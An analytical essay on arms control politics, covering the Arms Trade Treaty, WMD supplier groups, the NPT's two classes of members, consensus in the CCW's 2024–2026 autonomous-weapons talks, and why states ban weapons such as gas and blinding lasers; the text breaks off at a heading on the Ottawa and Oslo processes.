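Opponents of the Arms Trade Treaty in the United States argued that it threatened national sovereignty. The National Rifle Association warned that it would lead to a register of gun owners, because it encourages importing states to keep records of end users. Supporters replied that keeping these records was optional and that the preamble recognises each state's exclusive right to regulate arms within its territory. The American Bar Association's human rights centre concluded in 2013 that the treaty was compatible with the constitutional right to bear arms. The supporters had the stronger argument, because the treaty governs transfers between countries and does not require states to restrict domestic ownership.

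The opponents' argument about foreign policy was stronger. They said vague standards would give foreign governments and campaigners a way to challenge sales to Israel or Taiwan. Supporters answered that American law already required officials to consider human rights and that Washington would make its own assessments. They read Article 7 correctly, but courts can hold a government to its own standards. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop sending parts for F-35 aircraft to Israel because of the risk of serious violations in Gaza. The Dutch Supreme Court later sent the decision back to the responsible minister to reassess.

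Critics also complained that the treaty would restrict the United States but not its competitors. Supporters thought it would help American firms by raising other exporters' standards towards American ones. The Senate was never close to the two-thirds majority that ratification requires. In March 2013 it voted 53 to 46 for a non-binding amendment against joining. Secretary of State John Kerry signed the treaty that September, but in 2019 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would not become a member.

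### Where the exporters stand in 2026

Of the ten largest arms exporters, France, Germany, China, Italy, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Spain are members of the Arms Trade Treaty. Together they account for about 35 per cent of world exports. The United States and Israel have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Russia has not signed. These three states, which the treaty does not bind, account for about 53 per cent. Importers have stayed out as well. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) reports that about 93 per cent of European states are members but only 23 per cent of Asian ones. India says that the treaty interferes with its right to buy arms abroad.

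China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, though its arms industry is state-owned and it had given the weakest possible answers to Efrat's questions in 2006. Joining may have required little of China, since members must report their trade each year but may leave out commercially sensitive or secret information. Only 46 members, or 40 per cent of those with a report due, filed on time for 2025, according to Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. China and Germany were among those that missed the deadline, according to ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026). Late reports had raised the figure to 61 per cent by 27 August 2026, according to the treaty secretariat's count in Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026).

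### Why exporters signed, and whether their sales changed

The members that export arms joined against the wishes of their arms industries, according to Jennifer Erickson's book *Dangerous Trade*, which she discusses with three reviewers in Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues' *Roundtable 9-14* (2017). Erickson interviewed 67 officials, campaigners, company staff and experts, mainly in Belgium, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Governments told her they expected to lose sales under the new standards and doubted that the standards would do much to reduce conflict. They signed so that other states would see them as responsible. They had seen governments earn credit for the landmine ban, and before 2009 they did not want to be grouped with the United States as opponents. Arms companies supported a treaty only after governments made clear that one was coming.

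One of the reviewers, Joshua Busby, suggests more material motives. Exporters with strict national rules might want competitors to face the same ones, and Britain had seen Iraq use British arms against British soldiers. Both motives are plausible for Britain, which led the campaign. But Erickson's interviews deserve some weight, because officials have little reason to invent a motive as unflattering as concern for appearances. The interviews are better evidence about Europe than about the United States, the largest exporter, since 18 took place in Belgium and only five in the United States.

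Signing the treaty did little to change what governments sold. Erickson compared the exports of 22 leading suppliers between 1981 and 2010 with the human rights records of their customers. In the mid-2000s the worst abusers seemed to receive a smaller share of small arms, but this result disappeared when she repeated the analysis over shifting periods. Her data end before the treaty existed, but they cover years in which EU governments had already accepted similar criteria in their 1998 code of conduct. She found that governments held back mainly when a sale might cause a scandal at home. Such a scandal requires published export data and campaigners who read it.

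In *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, Anna Stavrianakis (2018) argues that the Arms Trade Treaty accommodates militarism and barely addresses military spending or sales between Western states. In her view, exporters such as Britain use the treaty to present their existing trade as lawful and responsible. Her main example is Britain's sale of arms to Saudi Arabia for the war in Yemen. *Progressives, Pariahs and Sceptics*, published by E-International Relations, reports that several governments that abstained or voted against the treaty made a related complaint about Western double standards.

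That case went to court, and the outcome partly supports her. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes broke the laws of war. The government stopped issuing new licences, made the assessment, described the possible violations as isolated incidents and resumed licensing in July 2020. The standards forced officials to justify the sales and interrupted them for a year, but did not end them. Other exporters have suspended or refused sales to Saudi Arabia and, over Gaza, to Israel. Some of those exporters are outside the treaty, so the treaty cannot be the only cause of these decisions.

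Total export figures do not show whether the treaty has affected arms sales, because it was not meant to reduce their overall volume. World arms transfers were 9.2 per cent higher in 2021–25 than in the previous five years. Saudi imports fell by 31 per cent over the same period, which might reflect restraint or just the timing of large orders. The available evidence suggests that the treaty has had a modest effect on a few controversial sales but has not generally changed who can buy.

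### Why suppliers of WMD technology restrained themselves

Governments formed supplier groups for reactors, chemicals and rockets even though the companies that sold them also had customers to lose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union and France, which was then outside the NPT, began meeting in London the next year. They agreed to export listed items only under international safeguards and to exercise restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

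France and West Germany had large contracts at stake. France had agreed to build plutonium separation plants for South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany had signed a deal with Brazil that covered reactors, enrichment and plutonium separation. France gave up both plants under American pressure. West Germany kept its contract but said in 1977 that it would sell no more separation technology.

The Australia Group followed a similar shock. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and it turned out that Western firms had sold Iraq some of the ingredients. Governments added export controls separately, but their lists differed, so Iraq could buy in one country what another refused to sell. Fifteen governments met in Brussels in 1985 to align their lists.

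A calculation helps to explain why exporters cooperated here and not on tanks. Two states can each supply a plant that yields a profit of 10. If both offer it, each has an even chance of the order, so its average profit is 5. Once the buyer has the plant, both states suffer harm, because the buyer may threaten them, their allies or their forces. The table gives the first state's result for three levels of harm.

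| Harm to each supplier | Both offer | Both refuse | First offers, second refuses | First refuses, second offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| 8 | −3 | 0 | +2 | −8 |
| 12 | −7 | 0 | −2 | −12 |

With a harm of 3, both suppliers do better by selling and have no reason to agree on restraint. With a harm of 8, both gain if they refuse together, but each is tempted to cheat. With a harm of 12, neither wants to sell as long as the other refuses, but if the other will sell anyway, a supplier that refuses only loses the order.

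Most conventional arms sales resemble the first row. A rifle sold into a distant war mainly harms people there and hardly harms the seller, as in Efrat's theory. A plant that can make bomb material belongs in one of the lower rows, where suppliers need to know that nobody else will fill an order they refuse. The supplier groups provide some of this assurance. Members notify one another when they refuse an export, and they consult the government that refused it before selling the same item to the same buyer. This is easiest when there are few suppliers, because one defector can undo everyone else's restraint.

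Restraint also cost exporters less than it might seem, because nuclear exporters could still sell reactors under inspection and chemical firms could still sell to ordinary industry. The NPT also promised members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Efrat points out that African governments could not offer a comparable inducement for controls on small arms.

Commercial interests can still override the rules. From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 its members exempted India at American urging. American, French and Russian firms hoped to sell reactors there, though strategic interest in India also mattered. Many of the same exporters belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996 for conventional arms and related technology. Its members exchange information on sales but don't have to consult each other before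 approving a sale that another member has refused.

### Missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime limits exports of missiles but not its members' own arsenals. Seven Western governments founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms, and a range of 300 kilometres is enough to reach important targets in a regional war. Members should nearly always refuse to export such systems and should never export the factories to make them. They judge exports of less capable systems and components case by case.

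Shared danger is the better explanation for these rules, since a missile puts distant countries within its buyer's reach. Revulsion against the weapon cannot explain them, because the founders owned missiles themselves and most states regard them as ordinary military equipment. The founders also lost little export income under the rules, because they sold few long-range missiles and kept a large trade in aircraft that could deliver the same bombs.

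Suppliers needed compensation to give up valuable sales. In the early 1990s Russia planned to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian space agencies involved, then offered Russia access to the commercial launch market and cooperation in space. Russia dropped the technology transfer in 1993 and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime two years later. Suppliers outside the regime had less reason to hold back. China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of well over 2,000 kilometres in the late 1980s, and North Korea sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

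As with tanks and warships, no treaty limits missile possession worldwide. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound the United States and the Soviet Union and ended in 2019. An international code of conduct commits states only to report on their missile programmes and launches. Export controls require a supplier to forgo some sales, but a limit on possession would require it to give up weapons its own forces rely on.

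Even export restraint has weakened as new competitors have appeared. Chinese firms sold armed drones in the Middle East while the regime's rules restricted American sales. In July 2020 the United States announced it would stop applying the presumption of refusal to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, a category that covered the models its manufacturers most wanted to sell.

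## Major producers as both rule-makers and sellers

A state has a dual role when it both makes a large share of a weapon and has a leading part in writing the rules for it. For example, the five countries that the NPT allows to own nuclear weapons are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which decides what to do when the IAEA reports a breach of the treaty. Each of the five can veto that decision.

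A government with an export interest wants to protect sales, but one with a dual role may block a rule on a weapon it never sells, because the rule would limit its own forces. No state sells nuclear warheads, so lost income cannot explain why nuclear-armed states resist limits on them. Russia's arms exports have fallen sharply, yet in 2026 it was among the main opponents of new rules on autonomous weapons. A government can also block a rule on a weapon it doesn't yet own but expects to.

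Major producers use this position both to build controls that preserve their lead and to weaken controls that would bind them.

### The NPT's two classes of state

Under the NPT, a member counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members count as non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China are the only states that qualify. India did not test a device until 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

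Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept IAEA inspections. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides no inspectors. A majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, must approve any amendment, so any one of the five can block it.

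The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts after each had made a concession to the other. The Americans had dropped a plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, in which West Germany would have had a share. The Soviets had stopped insisting that American warheads leave Europe, as long as Americans kept control of them.

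### Collusion or a bargain

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to keep nuclear weapons from weaker states. In their view, the central agreement was between Washington and Moscow, which both stood to lose influence if more countries had the bomb.

Cooperation made it easier for each superpower to press its own allies. If the United States alone had threatened to withdraw protection from an ally that was building a bomb, the ally might have turned to the Soviet Union. With both superpowers opposed, the ally did not have that option. In the 1970s the United States used this kind of pressure to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The superpowers also helped each other directly. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test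 site in the Kalahari desert. Western governments then pressed South Africa, and no test took place there.

In a rival account, the NPT was a bargain in which the non-nuclear states won real concessions, and the drafting history gives this some support. The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and would have made the treaty permanent. After other governments objected, the revised draft of January 1968 added a duty to negotiate on disarmament, expanded the article on peaceful nuclear technology, and limited the treaty's life to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it.

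Of these concessions, access to nuclear technology had practical value for states that wanted reactors, but the duty to disarm has been much weaker because nobody can enforce it. The American and Soviet arsenals did shrink after the late 1980s, from roughly 65,000 warheads combined to less than a fifth of that, but most of the reductions came from agreements between the two countries and from the end of the Cold War.

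The 25-year limit gave non-nuclear states something to bargain with. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for stronger reviews every five years, a resolution on a Middle East zone free of WMD and a promise of a nuclear test ban by 1996. After that they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. The review conferences work by consensus, which nuclear-weapon states have used to block texts they dislike. In 2015 the United States and Britain, joined by Canada, rejected a text over its plan for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia alone rejected one over passages on the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its forces occupied.

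Both accounts leave out a third reason for joining. Many states did not want nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours had none, and the treaty gave them some assurance of that. This helps explain why membership kept growing after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States no longer had another superpower to collude with. That growth doesn't refute Coe and Vaynman, because the United States then had more power to press other states by itself. Collusion best explains why the treaty has two classes of member and why the superpowers put so much effort into it, but the concessions and the fear of nuclear-armed neighbours better explain why so many states accepted the lower class.

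### Arms control as a way to gain advantage

Many accounts of arms control assume that governments want to make war less likely or less destructive. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), adds that they also use it to gain an advantage over rivals. A government with this aim tries to limit the weapons in which its rivals are strong and keep those in which it leads out of the agreement.

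The American–Soviet Interim Agreement of 1972 shows how a numerical limit can favour one party. It froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Although the Soviet limit was higher, the agreement did not limit warheads, and the Americans had already begun to put several on each missile. By replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with a model that carried three, they could add 1,100 warheads without breaking the limit. The Soviet Union deployed similar missiles a few years later, so the American advantage did not last.

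An agreement can benefit one party even when the other is seeking an advantage. The Soviet Union accepted the 1972 limits because it also wanted to slow an expensive competition. Under the NPT, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states kept their monopoly, while other members gained protection from one another. A state that both makes the rules and sells what they cover may therefore support strict rules, including inspections, as long as they mainly restrict other states.

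### How the CCW came to work by consensus

The CCW grew out of public anger at weapons used in the Vietnam War, such as napalm and cluster bombs. In the early 1970s Sweden and several other countries proposed banning or restricting them, and took these proposals to a diplomatic conference that met in Geneva from 1974 to 1977 to update the laws of war. That conference could adopt a rule by a two-thirds majority, so the military powers could not count on blocking one. It eventually left specific weapons to a separate UN conference, which met in 1979 and 1980 and made decisions by consensus.

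Giovanni Mantilla (2023) calls this kind of manoeuvre "deflective cooperation" in an article of that name. Governments that dislike a proposal but would be embarrassed to reject it outright agree to cooperate, then steer the talks into a forum where they can control the result.

The convention's first protocols fit his explanation fairly well. One bans weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, which no major army relied on. Another forbids air attacks with incendiary weapons on military targets in populated areas, but leaves armies free to use napalm against troops elsewhere. Cluster munitions got no protocol. Still, the military powers accepted some limits, and in 1995 the same forum banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them.

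Consensus means that no state formally objects, even if some do not actively support the proposal. The CCW has 128 parties, so if all of them voted under a two-thirds rule, it would take 43 to stop a proposal, whereas under consensus it takes one. Supporters of a strong rule must therefore weaken it until the most reluctant government can tolerate it, or give it up.

Governments that defend the consensus rule say it keeps the military powers in the talks. India argued in September 2026 that the CCW was the right forum because it brings those powers together with a wider membership, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory talks. Campaigners object that some powers attend only to prevent a result. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years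 of stalemate on states "weaponizing" consensus. The record since the 1990s supports the campaigners. The forum has produced no new restriction on a weapon in 30 years, according to The Guardian, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). Its 2003 protocol deals only with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. Many drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot steers them and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

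CCW members decided in 2013 to hold expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all members. The group agreed on some guiding principles but failed to agree on any recommendations in 2021. In *From "constructive ambiguity" to unambiguous destruction*, Acheson (2021) blames "the tyranny of consensus" and states that were developing such weapons.

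Members have changed the group's instructions in small steps. In 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so this wording let states work on the content without deciding whether it would bind them.

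The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate from his draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the draft a sufficient basis for a binding treaty, though it wanted some additions.

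In the final week of the talks, from 31 August to 4 September, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that Washington also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support. The two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to RBC-Ukraine. They removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

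The experts adopted the shortened text by consensus on 4 September. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies to such weapons. It calls for human judgement and control, for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and for people to remain accountable. But Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Under that reading, a commander could set the limits of an attack without ever seeing the individual targets.

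The United Nations transcript shows that delegates disagreed about how much the text had lost. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise human control. France said the text also lacked, among other things, legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change the terms of its own mission. The American delegate praised the passages on human judgement and the description of autonomous weapons, which the group had long been unable to agree on. The text is not binding, and it recommends only that the review conference endorse it and decide by consensus what to do next.

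### Russian and American reasons

Russia's delegate said that existing humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for further bans. He argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form. In November the Russian foreign ministry said it was "premature" to claim the time had come for restrictions, according to Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

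Russia's argument about reducing harm is plausible for some weapons, since a machine does not fire out of fear or exhaustion and may aim more accurately. The argument has more force against one of the ICRC's two proposed bans, on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, because that ban could forbid even an accurate weapon. The other would cover autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and would leave accurate, predictable ones alone.

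The United States also holds that existing law provides a framework, and it prefers guidelines to a treaty. Its delegate said in September that the experts needed several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups to work out how the law applies. She also proposed that states voluntarily share information on how they apply it to these weapons, which she thought would build confidence.

There is a practical case for caution, since a narrow definition might soon be obsolete and a broad one could cover the automatic guns that warships already use to shoot down incoming missiles. But the American delegate said that experts still had to clarify how the law applies and when states must review a modified weapon. If experts have not settled these questions after more than a decade, existing law alone gives commanders rather little guidance, which is a problem for the American position. The United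 States can answer that guidelines would fill the gaps. The dispute is then over whether a government should be free to ignore guidance it finds inconvenient.

### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The United States had not opposed an earlier resolution in December 2024, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it in the full Assembly, as Human Rights Watch reported.

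The CCW's review conference, which takes place every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Governments arrived with different proposals.

| Proposal | Time for talks | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding |
| The conference president | Two years | Binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
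| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
| Agreed on 21 November | Two years | Left open |

Reports of the European position conflict. The table follows a Human Rights Watch official's account in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. RBC-Ukraine, again relaying The Guardian, counts all three countries as opponents of a binding agreement. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the US broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among the supporters of such an agreement. The Human Rights Watch official's account best fits France's own statement in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument but would work towards one that everybody could support.

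Russia halted the conference on its first day by refusing to adopt the agenda unless observers, including the EU and campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state supported this demand, according to IBTimes UK. Russia had used the same tactic in 2024, when its objections to observers forced the CCW's annual meeting to take place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In 2026 the procedural disputes prevented a formal review of how states were applying the convention's existing protocols, one of the conference's main tasks.

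Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, but diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. Because decisions required consensus, Russia could block agreement on procedure as well as content, and each day spent debating the agenda left less time to discuss weapons.

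The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Governments told the experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, as saying that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gives the agreed verb as "elaborate".

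Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and said states had missed an opportunity, according to Anews. Both descriptions are fair. The experts must now produce an instrument, when previously they had to produce only its elements. But they must still agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can keep the instrument non-binding or block it.

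### Which producers resisted

States' positions on autonomous weapons only partly fit the dual role of rule-maker and seller. The United States, Russia and Israel develop advanced weapons and opposed binding rules. According to Le Poidevin, India and Turkey have also supported the American preference for guidelines. India sells few weapons but expects to need new ones, and its delegate warned in September against rules that would hinder research or stigmatise emerging technologies.

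Owning or wanting autonomous weapons does not by itself make a government oppose rules on them. China is a major producer of drones, yet it abstained in October, and The Guardian lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. A French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, told reporters that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The Guardian also lists Ukraine as a supporter, though it is developing more autonomous drones during a war.

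Public support for a treaty may also commit a government to less than it appears to. When a government knows that Russia or the United States will object, it can endorse binding rules without expecting to have to follow them. As with the small arms talks of 2001, an open opponent may spare other governments from having to object themselves. This makes it hard to know how many states would accept limits without the consensus rule. Anews reports that, by Stop Killer Robots' count, more than 95 countries backed a treaty at the November conference. Some of them might withdraw their support once negotiators turned to weapons that their own armies had ordered.

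Supporters could test this by moving the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Russia, India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against taking the subject outside the CCW. South Africa objects even though it wants a mandate to negotiate, because it fears that competing forums would deepen the divisions between states. A treaty adopted by majority could still set a standard and bind the states that joined, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they ratified it.

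## Stigma, military usefulness and humanitarian bans

Campaigners and sympathetic governments have twice moved talks on a weapon out of the CCW and agreed a ban elsewhere. They wrote the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines and the Oslo Convention on cluster munitions without the largest military powers, hoping that stigma would restrain states that did not join. Whether this can work depends on why states give up weapons.

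One explanation for humanitarian bans is that states give up only weapons they don't need, so they lose nothing and can take credit for being humane. Another is that stigma can make a government renounce a weapon its army would still use.

Explanations based on stigma and on military usefulness both predict a ban on a weapon that is horrible and useless, so such bans cannot show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ in other cases.

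| Situation | If usefulness decides | If stigma decides |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon would help, and the enemy cannot reply in kind | The army uses it | The army may hold back |
| A state breaks a ban | It defends the weapon openly | It denies or excuses what it did |
| A state stays outside a ban | It carries on as before | It changes its behaviour anyway |
| A member comes under threat | It leaves | It stays, or pays a political price for leaving |

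A weapon's military usefulness is hard to judge after it is banned. Armies stop developing it, so after a few decades it looks worse than its rivals even if it once had promise. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* adds that negotiating a humanitarian ban can lower a weapon's perceived strategic value. Soldiers' opinions from before the ban are therefore better evidence of a weapon's usefulness than their opinions now.

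### Traits that make a weapon easier or harder to ban

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre sort the factors that have shaped past arms control into two groups. The first group determines whether states want a rule. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate harm to civilians, and danger to political or military stability. The second group determines whether a rule can work. The rule should be clear, states should be able to comply and check that others do, and its success should depend on as few states as possible.

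Some earlier rules failed on these practical points. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned only gas spread by projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915 without breaking the wording. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing cities, but that restraint collapsed after German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans survive wartime better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

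This explanation puts most weight on military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet states have renounced gas much more widely, a difference it attributes to the unique political power that nuclear weapons give their owners.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reaches a similar view from a longer list of cases and identifies six traits.

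| Trait | Effect on regulation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Harder if the weapon reaches protected enemies or can decide a war | Aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| Novelty | Mixed: soldiers distrust unfamiliar weapons, but governments often prefer to wait and see | Submarines |
| Deployment | Easier before armies rely on the weapon | Blinding lasers |
| Medical compatibility | Harder if field hospitals can treat the wounds | Ordinary bullets |
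| Disruptiveness | Harder if the weapon threatens to upset the military order | Crossbows, firearms |
| Notoriety | Easier if the public loathes the weapon | Anti-personnel mines |

Watts thinks effectiveness may matter most, but he accepts that patient campaigning can make even a useful and widespread weapon notorious enough to regulate. His list of traits describes cases better than it predicts them, because novelty can count for or against regulation and he gives no weights for cases where the traits conflict. Poison is one such case, since it disrupts societies and yet states banned it early. He suggests that poison disrupted politics, through assassination, more than it disrupted battles.

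Stigma can also affect the use of a weapon without affecting its ownership. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, note that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or in other crises of its first nuclear decade, when it had little retaliation to fear. They attribute this partly to chance and military doubts, but also to a growing American view that the weapons were disproportionate. Nuclear-armed states still kept their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons on humanitarian grounds, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

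### Poison gas

The ban on gas began in 1899, when delegates at The Hague outlawed asphyxiating shells, which nobody yet had. According to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates did so largely because they thought the matter unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and funding, but instead frightened the public into supporting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a complete prohibition on use, although a committee of experts had advised treating gas like high explosive. That treaty never took effect, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol reused its clause, and delegates could tell themselves that they were only restating an old rule.

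The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that this legal history, rather than any unique cruelty, set gas apart. Soldiers who had experienced gas disagreed about whether it was worse than shelling. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

The best test of the two explanations comes from the Pacific war. Japanese troops were fighting from caves and tunnels, and the American general Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses", but the United States never used it. Japan had used gas in China, so Price and Tannenwald overstate their case when they say there was no threat of retaliation in kind, but Japan could not have retaliated on anything like the American scale.

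American troops attacked the same caves with flamethrowers, which kill at least as horribly as gas. Usefulness alone does not easily explain why they used fire and withheld gas. Part of the answer, according to Watts, is that gas acts slowly and may drift back over the attacker, though Waitt evidently thought these drawbacks manageable. American forces were also poorly prepared for gas warfare, partly because of earlier legal and moral opposition to it. Luck mattered too, since President Roosevelt personally disliked gas and President Truman seems not to have. Price therefore leaves open what would have happened in a longer campaign. In Europe, fear of retaliation explains most of Hitler's restraint.

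The military historian Bret Devereaux makes the opposite case in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020). He observes that the few states that have resorted to gas lack first-rate armies. Strong modern armies survive by dispersing, hiding and moving, so they are poor targets for gas, which works best on troops who stay in place. Masks and protective suits also stop gas far better than any equipment stops blast or shell fragments.

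Devereaux's argument explains well why a strong army loses little today by giving up gas, but not why weak armies, which have more to gain from it, have used it so seldom and with such embarrassment. In 1915 Germany argued openly that gas was no crueller than artillery. Iraq admitted its gas attacks on Iran only in the last year of their war, and even then claimed to support the general ban. After the gas attack in Syria in August 2013, both sides denied responsibility, which Price (2013) took as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. They may have feared punishment more than shame, but the punishment depended on the stigma. The American government threatened force over gas, although conventional weapons had killed most of the war's 100,000 dead.

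European governments felt the stigma against gas less strongly in colonial wars than in wars among themselves. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

### Blinding lasers and incendiary weapons

Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the original CCW talks, and other states rejected it. Some doubted that blinding a soldier was worse than killing him, and armies feared losing the lasers they used to measure distances and mark targets. The ICRC held meetings from 1989 to 1991 at which experts described how a laser can boil eye tissue and how blindness affects people for life. The United States resisted regulation until 1995, when CCW members adopted a protocol against the weapons. The protocol had 110 parties as of July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

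The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes, so armies kept their other lasers. Watts thinks governments concluded that a blinding laser offered little that a rifle didn't, since both need a clear line to the target. However, some of the studies predicted that it would devastate enemy morale, which an army might well value. The weapon was horrible and of doubtful use, so stigma and low military usefulness both predict the ban. The case is better evidence about timing, because the weapon was not yet in service and no army had to give up something it already relied on.

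Incendiary weapons also cause horrible wounds, but armies had used them for decades. In the early 1930s Britain proposed a ban on their use and production at the League of Nations disarmament conference. The proposal had wide support but failed along with the conference. Many states again wanted a ban after the Vietnam War, but the CCW protocol of 1980 only limits attacks near civilians. It restricts air attacks but allows ground forces to use incendiaries near civilians if the target is clearly separate from them and the attackers take precautions. It also exempts munitions meant mainly for smoke or illumination, including many that contain white phosphorus.

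Watts attributes these weak rules to fire's ability to reach troops in bunkers and caves. This explanation fits the protocol's text well but later practice less well. Price reports that napalm has largely disappeared from the battlefield, mostly because of the controversy over Vietnam. Armies have also acquired more accurate bombs since then, so stigma is probably only part of the reason.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

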